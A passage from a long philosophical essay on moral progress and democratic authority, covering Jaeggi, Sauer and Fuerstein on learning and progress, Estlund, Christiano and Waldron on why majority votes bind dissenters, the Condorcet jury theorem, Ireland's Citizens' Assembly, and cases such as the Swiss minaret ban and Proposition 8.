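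Jaeggi doesn't want to abandon the idea of progress altogether. In *Norm Smuggling*, Ebner-Landy explains that Jaeggi sees a kind of bad faith in people who disown it but still accuse governments of regression.

### Whether learning is sufficient or necessary

Sauer argues that learning is neither sufficient nor necessary for progress. He cites the Wannsee Conference of January 1942, where Nazi officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, to show that learning is not sufficient. The officials drew on experience to solve what they regarded as a problem, and the result was the opposite of progress.

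Jaeggi has a partial answer. She says that making something function again is not enough for progress, since regressive solutions can do that too. People must also come to understand themselves and their situation better and overcome self-deception. The officials at Wannsee did neither, and their whole project rested on racial myths. The example therefore refutes the view that any practical learning is progress, which isn't quite Jaeggi's view.

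Sauer argues that progress does not require learning, citing bans on thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it, and the legal recognition of same-sex marriage. He says that society did not unblock or enrich its ability to solve problems in either case. Thalidomide is a poor example, because governments responded to the disaster by tightening their rules for approving new drugs, which looks very much like second-order learning. The example of same-sex marriage is debatable. Sauer sees the change as opening an existing institution to more people, while Jaeggi sees a society that revised its understanding of marriage and gave up rigid gender roles.

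Sauer's more general point is stronger. When infant mortality falls from 40 per cent to almost nothing, the change is good because fewer children die, not because of anything people may have learned in bringing it about. Jaeggi can agree that the children's survival is good and still refuse to call an improvement "progress" if it didn't come from learning, so part of the dispute is about the word. But she also claims that progress comes before the good. The infant mortality example counts against this, since nobody needs a theory of learning to know that children's deaths are bad.

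Fuerstein (2025) asks in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony* how Jaeggi can tell learning from its opposite. Supporters of Donald Trump and of the German party AfD would say experience has taught them that mass immigration was a mistake. Fuerstein thinks they are dangerously wrong, but he would explain why by pointing to errors in their moral and factual views. He argues that we can call a change of mind "learning" only if we already have a standard by which the new view is better. The same is true of "bias" and "self-deception", and an understanding can be "expanded" by taking in falsehoods.

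Accurate information wouldn't settle the matter either, because someone can accept that gender roles are social conventions and still prefer a society with traditional ones. To show that this preference is regressive, Jaeggi would need to make a claim about what women are entitled to, which is a judgment about outcomes.

Fuerstein argues that without such a standard, Jaeggi's theory can't support the verdicts she wants about women's rights or the far right in Western countries. But any such standard also applies to other countries, so one can use it to compare gender equality in Pakistan and Sweden. Such comparisons will tend to favour the West. On the United Nations' Gender Inequality Index, only one of the top ten countries and four of the top twenty are non-Western. Fuerstein calls the result "weak hegemony", a ranking that places Western societies disproportionately near the top but doesn't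 entitle them to conquer others.

*Frontmatter* (2025), the contents page for the same issue of the journal *Analyse & Kritik*, lists Jaeggi's précis and seven commentaries but no reply from her. The précis says that judging a society against its own past doesn't automatically make it comparable with other societies. That may rule out a single overall ranking, but, as Fuerstein notes, societies could still be ranked issue by issue.

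### Equality inside the procedure

Fuerstein's preferred theory comes from John Dewey and openly relies on values. Under this theory, progress means that people become more satisfied with their social order, provided that they are well informed, have thought about it and sympathise with one another. Everyone's satisfaction counts equally. Fuerstein suspects that the idea of progress may itself be liberal. A traditionalist could measure progress by how closely people follow inherited customs. But when those customs make some group miserable, the traditionalist must say either that the group's misery doesn't matter or that its members misjudge what they need.

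Kitcher's procedure also assumes equality. A slaveholder has a stake in slavery, so the conversation must represent his perspective. But he may take part only if he regards the slaves with sympathy and as equals, and by then he has given up most of the views the conversation was supposed to examine. A looser rule would admit him as he is, but it would no longer guarantee that the conversation condemned slavery. *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded* (Lalumera, 2025) raises a related concern about the tension between including everyone and requiring participants to be virtuous.

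Kitcher could say that he found these rules in history rather than choosing them himself. He arrives at them by studying clear cases of moral progress, much as philosophers of science study successful research to learn about good method. But someone has to decide which cases are clear. Kitcher studies the abolition of slavery rather than its spread because he is already confident that abolition was an improvement. Lane defends this as a way of finding out what the procedure is, and says it needn't mean that the outcomes make the procedure right. Yet Lane also holds that an acceptable theory must not contradict the clearest cases. So if a seemingly ideal conversation endorsed slavery, the conversation must have been flawed. This is an outcome constraint, a limit on what a procedure may decide, however fair it is.

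Equality may still be a good value to build in, but a proceduralist has to defend it by moral argument to people who reject it, and avoiding such arguments was one of the main attractions of the procedure.

### Judging by content

If moral argument is unavoidable, it seems more honest to judge outcomes directly and say that slavery is bad for slaves than to say that an ideal conversation would reject it. This also better explains why the conversation would reject it. Informed and sympathetic people would object to slavery because of what it does to slaves, and it would harm slaves whether or not anyone held the conversation.

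Philosophers who judge by content disagree about what makes their standards correct. Michael Huemer thinks that moral progress involves discovering moral facts that don't depend on what anyone believes. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer says the main argument for such views is that societies have converged on shared values over time, which is easier to explain if there are moral facts to discover. He rejects this argument because he thinks societies agreed on many basic values all along. His own theory requires neither independent moral facts nor a final state of perfection. It counts both better norms and better social conditions as progress, including gains in well-being, equality and liberty.

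Buchanan and Powell say that they are assuming "a broadly liberal moral perspective" when they count the removal of unjustified moral prohibitions as progress. Sauer shares that perspective but understands why readers who don't share it may feel dissatisfied.

Those readers can say that the standard is parochial. Modern liberals condemn foot-binding, but if they had been born in imperial China they might have approved of it just as confidently. Sodoma, in *Functionalist Conceptions of Moral Progress and the Plurality of Ways of Life*, adds the practical worry that theories on which all improving societies must become more alike can turn one society's history into a programme for everyone else. She would rather judge a moral code by how well it performs its function, such as enabling people to cooperate, because quite different codes might do this well. She acknowledges that an oppressive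 code might perform the function too, and assumes that some version of the theory can deal with this. She also concedes that any standard will reflect the culture that produced it.

Sauer again answers the practical worry by saying that judging a practice worse doesn't license anyone to intervene, or imply that the people who live with it are worse people. Those who live under a theocracy or apartheid are usually trapped, since few of them can change anything alone. He adds that if a ban on criticism across cultures stopped Europeans from criticising the societies they colonised, it would also stop the colonised from criticising colonialism.

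These are good replies to the fear that people will misuse a standard, but they don't show that the standard is correct. To show that, Sauer proposes asking which of two practices people prefer after trying both, a test in the spirit of John Stuart Mill. He says he knows of no society that gave up slavery and later wanted it back.

At least one case is awkward for Sauer's test. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon's government restored it in 1802 with the support of planters. The planters had lived under both systems, though never as slaves, and many former slaves took up arms to stay free. Sauer can fairly say that the freed people's preference matters most, because they knew what it was like to be enslaved. But the planters would not have agreed that their preference mattered at all, so his test depends on treating people as equals, just as Kitcher's conversation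 does.

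## Why a collective moral decision should bind those who disagree

A society often has to settle a moral question on which its members disagree. Suppose a country votes in a fair referendum to keep the death penalty. Maria, who voted to abolish it, thinks every execution is a murder. She can think the majority was wrong and still believe she must comply with its decision, for example by paying the taxes that fund the prisons and by not helping condemned prisoners escape. The vote may give her a reason to obey without giving her a reason to change her values.

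Political philosophers say that a decision has authority if people have a moral duty to obey it, and legitimacy if the state may enforce it. Ammann uses "legitimate" in a different sense, which concerns how a person's values change.

### Why being right is not enough

On the simplest view, a decision binds people if and only if it is correct. The American philosopher David Estlund, in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, calls this a correctness theory and attributes it to Rousseau. Rousseau held that a proper vote discovers the general will, which is whatever the wills of all citizens have in common, and that an outvoted citizen has learned that she was mistaken about it. Maria would then have to give up her view of executions because she was outvoted. Rawls thought that citizens must submit their conduct to a vote, but "they do not submit their judgment".

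A follower of Rousseau might reply that Maria should defer if the majority is reliable enough. Estlund imagines a deck of 1,000 cards, each with a moral statement, and supposes you accept that 999 of the statements are true. You draw the statement that physician-assisted suicide is sometimes permissible, on which you had no strong view. Estlund thinks you could grant that the statement is almost certainly true and still not accept it. This is hard to believe, since being almost certain of something seems very much like accepting it. He also argues, more simply, that Maria can trust the majority only if she thinks voters usually judge such questions well, and from her standpoint their vote for executions is evidence that they don't.

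If a correct decision doesn't bind people merely because it is correct, being wise enough to reach it doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls the assumption that expertise confers authority the expert/boss fallacy. A surgeon knows better than her patient which operation he needs, but her right to operate comes mainly from his consent. Similarly, a reformer who knows whether executions are wrong still has to explain, in Estlund's words, "what makes you boss".

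### Agreement among free and equal people

In *Between Facts and Norms*, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposes the discourse principle: a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discourse. By this he means a discussion that excludes nobody and in which people are persuaded only by the better argument.

In Joshua Cohen's ideal deliberative procedure, participants are bound only by the results of their own deliberation. They give reasons for what they propose, and nobody's wealth or power affects their chance to contribute. They aim for consensus and vote if they can't reach it. For Cohen, an outcome is legitimate if and only if free and equal people would agree to it after reasoning in this way. He thinks real institutions should mirror this ideal as far as they can.

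Because both philosophers ask what people could or would agree to, Maria's actual refusal doesn't by itself defeat the decision. But the losers of a real majority vote lack the veto that every participant has in an ideal discussion, which ends only in unanimous agreement. This difference matters most to Maria. Habermas tries to reduce it by treating a majority decision as an interim result of a continuing discussion, so that the losers comply for now and keep arguing. This is less reassuring when a later majority can't undo the mistake, as when a prisoner has been executed.

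Philosophers also dispute whether a vote can be mistaken under these ideals. Cohen writes that deliberation determines what is good. Estlund replies that, on Cohen's own view, only ideal deliberation can do this, so an actual vote can get it wrong. Estlund has also accused Habermas of "political nihilism", roughly the view that no standard outside the procedure makes a political decision better or worse. Trejo-Mathys answers in *Authority, Legitimacy and Epistemic Accounts of Democratic Law* that the charge is false and rests on a misunderstanding of Habermas.

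### Why not flip a coin

Fair proceduralists think a vote binds Maria, whether or not the result is correct, because it gave her the same chance as everyone else to influence that result.

Estlund objects that flipping a coin is also fair. It treats all citizens equally, since none of them can influence the result, and it saves the cost of a campaign. Yet hardly anyone would think that Maria had to accept executions because a coin came up heads.

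Requiring citizens to discuss the matter first doesn't solve the problem, because after a full discussion they could choose at random among the options that still had a supporter. This would be as fair as a vote, so anyone who prefers the vote must expect something more from it than fairness. If a fair proceduralist replies that deliberation gives better reasons more influence, she is no longer relying on fairness alone, because the reasons must be better by some standard outside the procedure.

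Her stronger reply is that a vote, unlike a coin flip, tends to select what most people think best. This difference is real and involves no claim about truth, but she still has to explain why Maria should care what most people think. One explanation is that many people's judgments are likely to be sound, which is close to Estlund's view. Another is that ignoring their judgments would be disrespectful. So the coin flip is a good objection to bare fairness, but it doesn't show that authority must depend on finding the truth.

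### Estlund's epistemic proceduralism

Estlund concludes that a vote has authority partly because it tends to get things right, even though it often fails. His argument has five steps:

1. Some political decisions are better than others. He means only that if sex discrimination is unjust, for example, then it is true that it is unjust.
2. A procedure has authority only if it does better than chance at finding the better decisions.
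3. Every qualified point of view must be able to accept that it does. People who think their race has a right to rule others hold a disqualified view, so their objections don't count. An atheist's view is qualified even if Catholicism is true.
4. Among the procedures that pass these tests, the most accurate one has authority. Rule by the wise fails, because reasonable people disagree about who is wise. Estlund thinks some form of democracy is the most accurate of those that remain.
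5. The decisions of that procedure bind people even when they are mistaken, within limits.

He compares this with a jury trial. A jailer may not free a convicted man he believes is innocent, and neighbours may not punish an acquitted man they believe is guilty. The verdict binds them because trials are reasonably good at separating the guilty from the innocent. If jurors decided by drawing lots, it is hard to see why a jailer should follow their verdict. Likewise, Maria can believe that the referendum was properly run but reached the wrong answer, and that she must still comply.

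Estlund still has to explain how a fairly accurate procedure creates a duty for someone who never agreed to it. He argues that if there were no criminal courts and someone proposed a jury system, it would be wrong to refuse consent to its authority. A person can't escape a duty by refusing wrongly, so she is bound as if she had consented, which he calls normative consent. The idea sounds dangerous because a refusal usually counts even when it is wrong, so Estlund limits it to authority and excludes invasive acts. It may also be unnecessary, because whatever makes the refusal wrong, such as everyone's need for a common way to settle disputes, could create the duty directly.

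Another difficulty is explaining why the state should hold votes rather than pick one voter at random to make each decision alone, an arrangement Estlund calls Queen for a Day. This arrangement is fair, and it does better than chance if most voters do. Estlund says he knows of no strong moral argument for preferring ordinary voting. His theory favours voting only if it gives better results, which is a factual question about how well groups of voters judge.

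### Authority without a claim to accuracy

Fabienne Peter defends what she calls pure epistemic proceduralism, which does without Estlund's independent standard. In her view, a decision is legitimate if the process was both politically and epistemically fair. Political fairness includes an equal say, and epistemic fairness concerns how people exchange knowledge and criticism. If campaigners in Maria's country refused to listen to wrongly convicted people, the referendum would be epistemically unfair even if every vote counted equally.

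Peter doesn't have to show that voters do better than chance, which is a considerable advantage. But it is unclear why citizens should take criticism seriously if there is nothing for them to be right or wrong about. She could reply that nobody can identify the right answer independently of a fair inquiry. That is a reason to be modest about claiming to know the right answer, but it doesn't show that a decision can have authority when there is no right answer.

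Thomas Christiano bases authority on public equality. He argues that everyone's interests matter equally. But people disagree about what this requires, he adds, and they know their own lives best and tend to favour themselves. A society must therefore treat its members as equals in a way they can all see, and it does so by giving them an equal say. If Maria obstructs the decision, she puts her own judgment above that of her fellow citizens and so treats them as inferiors.

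This identifies the people Maria would wrong, which Estlund's account does less clearly. A coin toss could not replace the vote, because it treats people equally only by ignoring everyone's judgment. Estlund and Christiano are closer than this contrast suggests, since both also care about the quality of decisions. They differ most when citizens are likely to do worse than chance on the question being voted on. Estlund would then lose his ground for obedience, while Christiano could still appeal to equality, provided that the decision didn't itself deny anyone's equal standing.

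### What a majority of 101 can and cannot do

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem that seems to show that large groups judge very well. It assumes a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same chance *p* of being right, and the voters are independent, so that knowing whether one of them is right reveals nothing about the others. With 101 voters, the majority is right if at least 51 of them are. The probability of this is

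P = Σ C(101, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(101 − *k*), summed from *k* = 51 to 101,

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of 101. If each voter is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If each is right 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 16 per cent of the time. Majority voting amplifies whatever tendency the voters have.

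As a group grows, the accuracy of its majority approaches certainty, provided each voter is right more than half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems* calculates that a majority passes 80 per cent accuracy at 71 voters if each is right 55 per cent of the time, and at 1,771 voters if each is right 51 per cent.

Shared moral prejudice undermines both of Condorcet's assumptions. It threatens competence because people with a mistaken system of beliefs can be wrong far more often than a coin toss. Estlund gives the example of systematically racist or sexist voters deciding a question about race or sex. If 101 such voters each have a 45 per cent chance of being right, adding more of them makes the majority even less likely to be right.

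Prejudice threatens independence because voters acquire it from the same sources. A secret ballot stops them from copying one another, but they have still been influenced by the same schools, sermons and newspapers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, common causes usually make voters' errors occur together. In the extreme case, all 101 voters repeat what they read in one newspaper, and the majority is as reliable as that newspaper.

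An average can hide the problem even in a less extreme case. Suppose voters are right 65 per cent of the time on three-quarters of questions, and 25 per cent of the time on the remaining quarter, where a shared prejudice misleads them. On average they are right 55 per cent of the time, as before. But a majority of 101 voters will almost always be right on the ordinary questions and wrong on those affected by the prejudice, so it will be right about 75 per cent of the time instead of 84, and adding voters cannot raise that above 75. The errors also repeatedly harm the same people.

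The encyclopedia describes this as a general tension. Voters' errors look independent only when the influences they share are held fixed, but then the voters will be incompetent on some questions. For these and other reasons, Estlund doesn't rely on the theorem. He hopes instead that discussion might correct prejudices that a vote would only count.

### What discussion does to moral opinions

Discussion can change people's moral preferences, but not always by giving them reasons. In *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences*, Ferreira, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2026) report an experiment they ran in Lyon in 2019. They put 240 people into groups of five, randomly assigned each member a position from rich to poor, and asked everyone to rank seven ways of dividing money within the group. The most unequal division gave the richest member 26.50 euros and the poorest 1.50. The most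 equal gave everyone 11 euros, but the total was 5 euros lower. The rankings were private and could determine what people were paid.

After the first ranking, 175 participants discussed the divisions with their group in a written chat for ten minutes. The other 65 learned what their group members had chosen and wrote a short essay alone. Everyone then ranked the divisions again, moved to a new group, and ranked them a third time without discussing them with that group.

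Among those who chatted, the share who put the equal division first rose from 46 to 65 per cent, then fell to 55 per cent in the new groups. Those who wrote essays changed their views much less. The rich members, for whom equality was expensive, became much more egalitarian after the chat, then mostly returned to their earlier views. The middle members, who received 11 euros under every division, largely kept their new views.

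Ferreira and colleagues infer that attachment to the group explains most of the rich members' shift, while the middle members responded to arguments and to what others had chosen. To infer this, they have to assume that attachment to the old group stops mattering when people join a new one. Most participants were students, and the researchers did not preregister the study. Still, a shift that fades when people change groups is weak evidence that anyone was persuaded.

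People respond to what others think even without discussing it. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with 2,159 people. Some saw brief summaries of how divided or how certain others were about everyday moral dilemmas, and the rest did a control task. After participants saw that others disagreed among themselves, 15.9 per cent of judgments weakened, compared with 5.3 per cent in the control group. This response can be reasonable, since disagreement may be a sign that one has missed something, but it isn't the exchange of reasons that Habermas and Cohen describe.

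Discussion may not bring people closer together either. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes a large literature on whether deliberation reduces polarization or makes it worse, which may depend on who is in the group and on the setting. However, in *Deliberation and Polarization*, a preregistered experiment in which 216 people divided money between themselves and a refugee organisation, discussion moved even like-minded groups towards fairer divisions, although some theorists expect such groups to drive their members to extremes.

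### Ireland's Citizens' Assembly

Ireland's decision on abortion is one of the closest real approximations to Cohen's ideal. The Eighth Amendment, which voters added to the constitution in 1983, gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's and so ruled out abortion in nearly all cases. In 2016 parliament asked a Citizens' Assembly to consider the amendment. According to the Irish Examiner's *Citizens Assembly makes historic call to legislate for abortion*, the Assembly had 99 randomly selected members, and Mary Laffoy, a Supreme Court judge, chaired it.

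The members met over five weekends. They heard from experts and from women whom the law had affected, and talked at small tables, each with a facilitator. They also suggested issues for the ballot papers and revised some of the wording. The Citizens' Assembly (2017) published the results of its secret votes:

- Members voted by 79 to 12 against keeping the provision in full.
- They voted by 50 to 39 to replace or amend it instead of simply deleting it.
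- They voted by 51 to 38 for a replacement that explicitly let parliament legislate on abortion.
- 64 per cent said that abortion should be lawful without restriction as to reasons. Of these, 48 per cent wanted a limit of 12 weeks, 44 per cent a limit of 22 weeks, and 8 per cent no limit.

Even with this careful procedure, the Assembly's vote for replacement caused some confusion when campaigners had called for "repeal". I-CONnect's *Considering the First Phase of Ireland’s Citizen Assembly* attributes the confusion partly to the order of the ballots. A committee of Ireland's parliament then recommended simple repeal (Oireachtas, 2017). In May 2018 about 66 per cent of voters approved an amendment that removed the old provision and let parliament regulate abortion by law, which was close to what the Assembly had proposed.

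The similarity of the results doesn't show that the Assembly persuaded the country. Most voters never attended it, campaigners had been working to change opinion for years, and we can't know how Ireland would have voted without it. The ballots record only what members thought at the end, not how many had changed their minds. Above all, they can't show that the decision was right. Someone who believes that a foetus has a full right to life will say that the procedure left out the party with most at stake, and better facilitation would not answer that objection.

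She may still have to comply. The Assembly had no authority over her, because it only gave advice and she had no say in it. But she had an equal vote in the referendum, which came after a long public argument. Complying means she may not block the doors of a clinic. She can still call abortion wrong and campaign to restore the ban, and the law passed after the referendum lets doctors who share her view refuse to perform abortions.

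About two-thirds of voters approved the Eighth Amendment in 1983, and about two-thirds removed it in 2018. The two majorities can hardly both have been right about abortion, so on a correctness theory at least one of the results never bound anybody. Estlund and Christiano can say that both were binding, at least as a general rule. This is easier to accept for the 2018 vote, which required its opponents to tolerate other people's abortions. The 1983 vote required women to continue pregnancies against their will, and a woman in that position could reasonably ask whether any majority had the right to decide this for her.

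## When a fair vote makes things morally worse

A vote can be binding and still be a mistake. Democratically ratified regress occurs when a change that a society's members approved in a fair vote makes the society morally worse. Such cases are the hardest test of the process criterion, because anyone who judges changes only by their process has to accept them.

A clean test of the process criterion needs a real vote with an honest count, an open debate in which opponents can make their case, and no intimidation. If any of these is missing, a defender of the criterion can blame the bad result on the bad process. Many of the usual examples lack at least one of the three.

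### Why 1933 is a poor example

The vote sometimes described as Germany voting its democracy away was not fair. The Reichstag passed the Enabling Act of 23 March 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, by 444 votes to 94. Armed members of the SA and SS surrounded the building, according to the Anne Frank House's *The Enabling Act*. The Nazi leadership also sent SS troops inside and kept out all 81 Communist deputies and 26 others, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Spectators cheer as Hitler leaves for the Reichstag*.

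The 444 yes votes would have been enough to pass the act even if every missing deputy had attended and voted no. The act needed a two-thirds majority, and EBSCO's *Enabling Act of 1933* gives the size of the Reichstag as 647 seats. But the deputies who voted yes did so among armed men, after Hitler had told them to choose between war and peace, and nobody can know how they would have voted in safety. The public did not vote on the act, and the Nazis had won only 44 per cent of the vote in the election earlier that month.

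### Two free votes against minorities

The Swiss minaret ban comes much closer to a clean test, because its opponents had full opportunity to argue against it. On 29 November 2009, 57.5 per cent of voters and a majority of the cantons approved a constitutional ban on building minarets. Swissinfo reported that polls had predicted a defeat and that the government, most parties, the churches and the business community had opposed the ban.

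Supporters argued that minarets were political symbols and that a ban would resist the "Islamization" of Switzerland. Some feminists joined them, according to Ballotpedia's *Swiss Minaret Construction Ban, 2009*. The government had concluded a year earlier that the proposal violated human rights and contradicted the constitution's core values (Swiss Federal Department of Justice and Police, 2009). The material harm is small, because Muslims can still build mosques and the four existing minarets remain. But Muslim congregations may not build a tower as Christian parishes can. By any standard that gives people of different faiths equal liberty, the ban was a change for the worse.

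The votes were counted honestly, but many of the people affected could not vote. About 400,000 Muslims lived in Switzerland, according to RFE/RL, and most were not citizens. Their votes would probably not have changed the result, because the ban won by 401,170 votes, according to Wikipedia's *2009 Swiss minaret referendum*, and many of the 400,000 were children. Still, a procedure can wrong people by excluding them, even if they would have lost anyway.

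The minaret ban is still in force. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights dismissed two complaints against it because the complainants had no plans to build a minaret. Ten years later Swiss voters narrowly approved a ban on covering the face in public, which many people saw as another measure against Muslims.

In California, the people who lost a right could at least vote on whether to keep it. The state's supreme court opened marriage to same-sex couples in May 2008, and about 18,000 couples married. In November about 52 per cent of voters approved Proposition 8, which amended the state constitution to recognise only marriages between a man and a woman. Both sides raised tens of millions of dollars and campaigned freely. A federal judge struck the amendment down in 2010, and same-sex weddings resumed in 2013 after the US Supreme Court held that the measure's sponsors had no standing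 to appeal. In 2024 more than 60 per cent of voters chose to remove the amendment's wording from the constitution.

Legislatures can also make things morally worse, as critics said of Uganda's 2023 law against homosexuality and of a bill in Gambia to repeal the ban on female genital cutting.

A defender of the process criterion could say that the Swiss and Californian votes were unfair because prejudice influenced the voters. She may well be right, but if her only evidence of prejudice is that the voters chose badly, she is judging the process by its outcome. To avoid this, she has to identify a fault that would count against the procedure even if the result had been good.

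### When voters decide for people who have no vote

Excluding people from the vote is such a fault, and the clearest case is Appenzell Innerrhoden, the smallest Swiss canton by population. Its citizens vote on cantonal matters by raising their hands at an open-air assembly, the Landsgemeinde. Swiss women gained the federal vote in 1971, in a referendum open only to men. Only 28.7 per cent of the men in Appenzell Innerrhoden supported it, according to Le News' *Swiss fact some Swiss women had to wait until 1991 to vote* (2017). The canton's men then refused women the cantonal vote in 1973, 1982 and April 1990.

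Before the last refusal, a resident named Theresa Rohner had complained to the Federal Court, which gave the assembly another chance to admit women. The men dismissed the proposal in 28 seconds, according to the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, and anonymous callers threatened Rohner. She and about a hundred other women and men then went back to court. On 27 November 1990 the judges ruled that the words "citizens" and "other Swiss nationals" in the canton's constitution must include women.

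These votes were not strictly regress, because the men were keeping an old injustice rather than creating a new one. But they show why "everyone eligible had an equal vote" is too weak a test of fairness, since even an electorate limited to one family would pass it. The existing voters can't fix this by voting on who else may join, because the excluded people have no say in that vote either.

Deciding who should be included is harder. If everyone affected by a decision must have a vote, foreigners should vote on tariffs and future generations on pensions. A narrower rule would include all adults who live permanently under the laws being voted on. The women of Appenzell Innerrhoden clearly qualify, and so do many of the Muslims who couldn't vote on minarets.

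People excluded from voting sometimes gain the right to vote anyway. Swiss men gave women the vote in federal elections, and men in most of the other cantons did the same for cantonal elections. But the women depended on the goodwill of men who had no duty to answer to them, and they waited 53 years longer than women in Germany.

The Los Angeles Times' *Male Voters’ Bastion Falls in Switzerland* reported that when women first joined the assembly, in April 1991, one speaker called the court's ruling "outside interference". The court had relied on an equality clause that Swiss voters, women included, added to the federal constitution in 1981. So the outside rule came from a more inclusive procedure than the local rule it displaced. The same defence couldn't be made for overruling the minaret ban, because the national electorate had written the ban into the federal constitution.

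### Where limits on the majority come from

If a fair vote can still go badly wrong, one response is to limit which outcomes are acceptable. Even Estlund's epistemic proceduralism, which holds that some mistaken decisions are binding, needs such limits. Philosophers derive them in two ways.

Some theorists start from the values that justify voting. Christiano holds that a majority's authority rests on the public equality of citizens, and that a majority destroys this basis when it takes away a minority's vote or basic liberties. The political theorist Corey Brettschneider argues similarly that democracy rests on three core values: political autonomy, equality of interests and reciprocity, which requires citizens to justify coercion to one another. These values support majority rule but also limit what a majority may do. Still, he thinks something democratic is lost when a court overrules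 voters, even if its ruling protects the core values better than the vote did.

The other kind of constraint is a moral limit that would hold regardless of why democracy is valuable. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, is the usual representative of this view because he described individual rights as "trumps" over collective goals. For example, a majority may not imprison an innocent man to calm the public, because of what this would do to him.

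Constraints on majority rule that come from the values behind voting agree in many cases with constraints that are independent of those values. Both forbid imprisoning an innocent man, for example, because it wrongs him and also denies him equal standing. The two kinds can disagree when the victims have no claim to be political equals. Suppose a country with universal suffrage votes to legalise torturing animals for sport. The vote excludes no citizen and the law treats all citizens alike, so it is hard to find anything in the values behind voting that forbids it. Anyone who thinks the majority had no right to pass this law needs an independent constraint.

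Constraints of the first kind are easier to defend to someone who already believes in democracy, but what they rule out depends on how much one thinks equality requires. Many supporters of Proposition 8 would have said that they respected gay people as equals and only disagreed about what marriage is.

### Waldron's objection

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) argues that disagreement of this sort makes outcome constraints much less useful than they seem. He imagines a society with a well-functioning legislature and courts, where most people care about rights but disagree in good faith about what rights there are. A rule that the legislature's decisions stand unless they violate rights would not help there, because people disagree about whether a law violates rights, and somebody would still have to decide by some procedure.

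Judges also decide by voting. On the US Supreme Court, five votes beat four, whatever the quality of the arguments. Waldron imagines a citizen on the losing side asking why these nine people should decide for her. Legislators could answer that she had an equal vote in choosing them. Judges can answer only that elected politicians appointed them, which is a much weaker justification.

Being outvoted does not make someone a victim of tyranny. Waldron distinguishes a decisional minority, the people who lost the vote, from a topical minority, the people whose rights the vote concerned. A man who voted against Proposition 8 because he supported his gay neighbours belonged only to the decisional minority. Waldron thinks people should worry most when the two groups coincide, as when white legislators outvote black legislators to preserve white privilege. He doesn't expect this to happen often where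 most people take rights seriously. In the 1960s, for example, Britain's parliament legalised homosexual acts between consenting men, liberalised abortion and abolished hanging for murder, without any court forcing it to.

Dworkin replies in *Freedom's Law* that majority rule is legitimate only if it respects rights, which brings him closer to Christiano. If terrorists vote on a hostage's fate, giving the hostage a vote doesn't make their decision legitimate. So Dworkin thinks democracy gains when a court correctly strikes down a law that violates this condition. Waldron answers that the condition is ambiguous. It could require people to have the correct view of one another's rights, but no actual society meets that standard. If it only requires them to try in good faith to work out what those rights are, a society can meet it and still disagree, so a majority may decide. This is a good answer,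 but it doesn't explain how the losing side can tell good faith from contempt.

### Replies to Waldron

Christiano replies that people disagree about procedures too. If disagreement about rights means we need a procedure, disagreement about the procedure should mean we need another one to choose it, and so on without end. Waldron says that a society has to choose some procedure anyway, and that Christiano hasn't shown the regress to be vicious. But Waldron stops the regress by appealing to political equality, which is a contested moral value. Since he relies on equality to justify majority rule, he can't object in principle to relying on it to limit majority rule.

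He also agrees with Dworkin that if an overcrowded lifeboat will sink unless someone goes overboard, the passengers may not choose the victim by majority vote. They may vote on a general rule, such as drawing straws. This concession seems to matter more than he allows, because a ban on minarets alone is closer to a vote on which passenger has to go, while a ban on all tall buildings resembles the vote on a rule.

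Another reply is that rights cases are like criminal trials, which favour the defendant because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. If violating a right is usually worse than protecting one too generously, it makes sense to give both the legislature and the courts a veto. Waldron points out that courts can also violate rights by striking down laws that protect them. American courts annulled about 170 labour laws between 1880 and 1935, often in the name of freedom of contract. The comparison with trials works best when only the state threatens the right, and less well when employers or neighbours do.

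Hutchinson (2009) thinks both sides wrongly assume that there are reliable grounds for correct decisions about rights. Without that assumption, he argues, arguments about outcomes depend on arguments about process. He goes too far, since the case against barring women from voting is about as reliable as moral arguments get.

The most important limit on Waldron's argument, which he states himself, is that it doesn't apply where prejudice is widespread or where the legislature doesn't represent people fairly. He also assumes universal adult suffrage, so Appenzell Innerrhoden fails his conditions. Whether Switzerland met them in 2009 is open to dispute.

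Waldron shows that accepting a moral limit on majorities doesn't settle who should enforce it. Someone can consistently believe that Swiss voters had no right to ban minarets and that no court should have the power to annul a constitutional amendment.

### Devices that limit majorities

Strong judicial review, which Waldron opposes, lets judges refuse to apply a law that violates rights. Under weak review, a court can only draw attention to the problem. British judges, for example, may declare a statute incompatible with human rights, but it stays in force unless parliament changes it. Dixon defends weak review in general and allows for stronger review where a democracy is in serious trouble. Weak review makes a judge's mistake easier to correct, but it leaves a minority with little protection from a determined majority.

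Judges can keep an injustice in place by declining to act. Swiss women asked the Federal Court to recognise their right to vote in the 1920s and again in 1956, when 1,414 of them filed a complaint. Legal Anthology's *The Protection of Political Rights for Woman in the Swiss Cantons* reports that the judges refused each time, saying in the later case that the matter was for the legislature.

Even a majority large enough to amend the constitution can't change what an unamendable clause protects. The drafters of West Germany's 1949 constitution had 1933 in mind when they wrote Article 79(3), which forbids amendments that affect human dignity, democracy, the rule of law or the basic federal structure. If judges misread such a clause, voters can't correct them by amendment. In 2008 Turkey's Constitutional Court relied on an unamendable clause that makes the state secular to annul amendments that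 would have let women wear headscarves at universities, although 411 of the 550 members of parliament had voted for them. Drafters can also be wrong. Until 1808 the US Constitution ruled out any amendment allowing Congress to ban the import of slaves.

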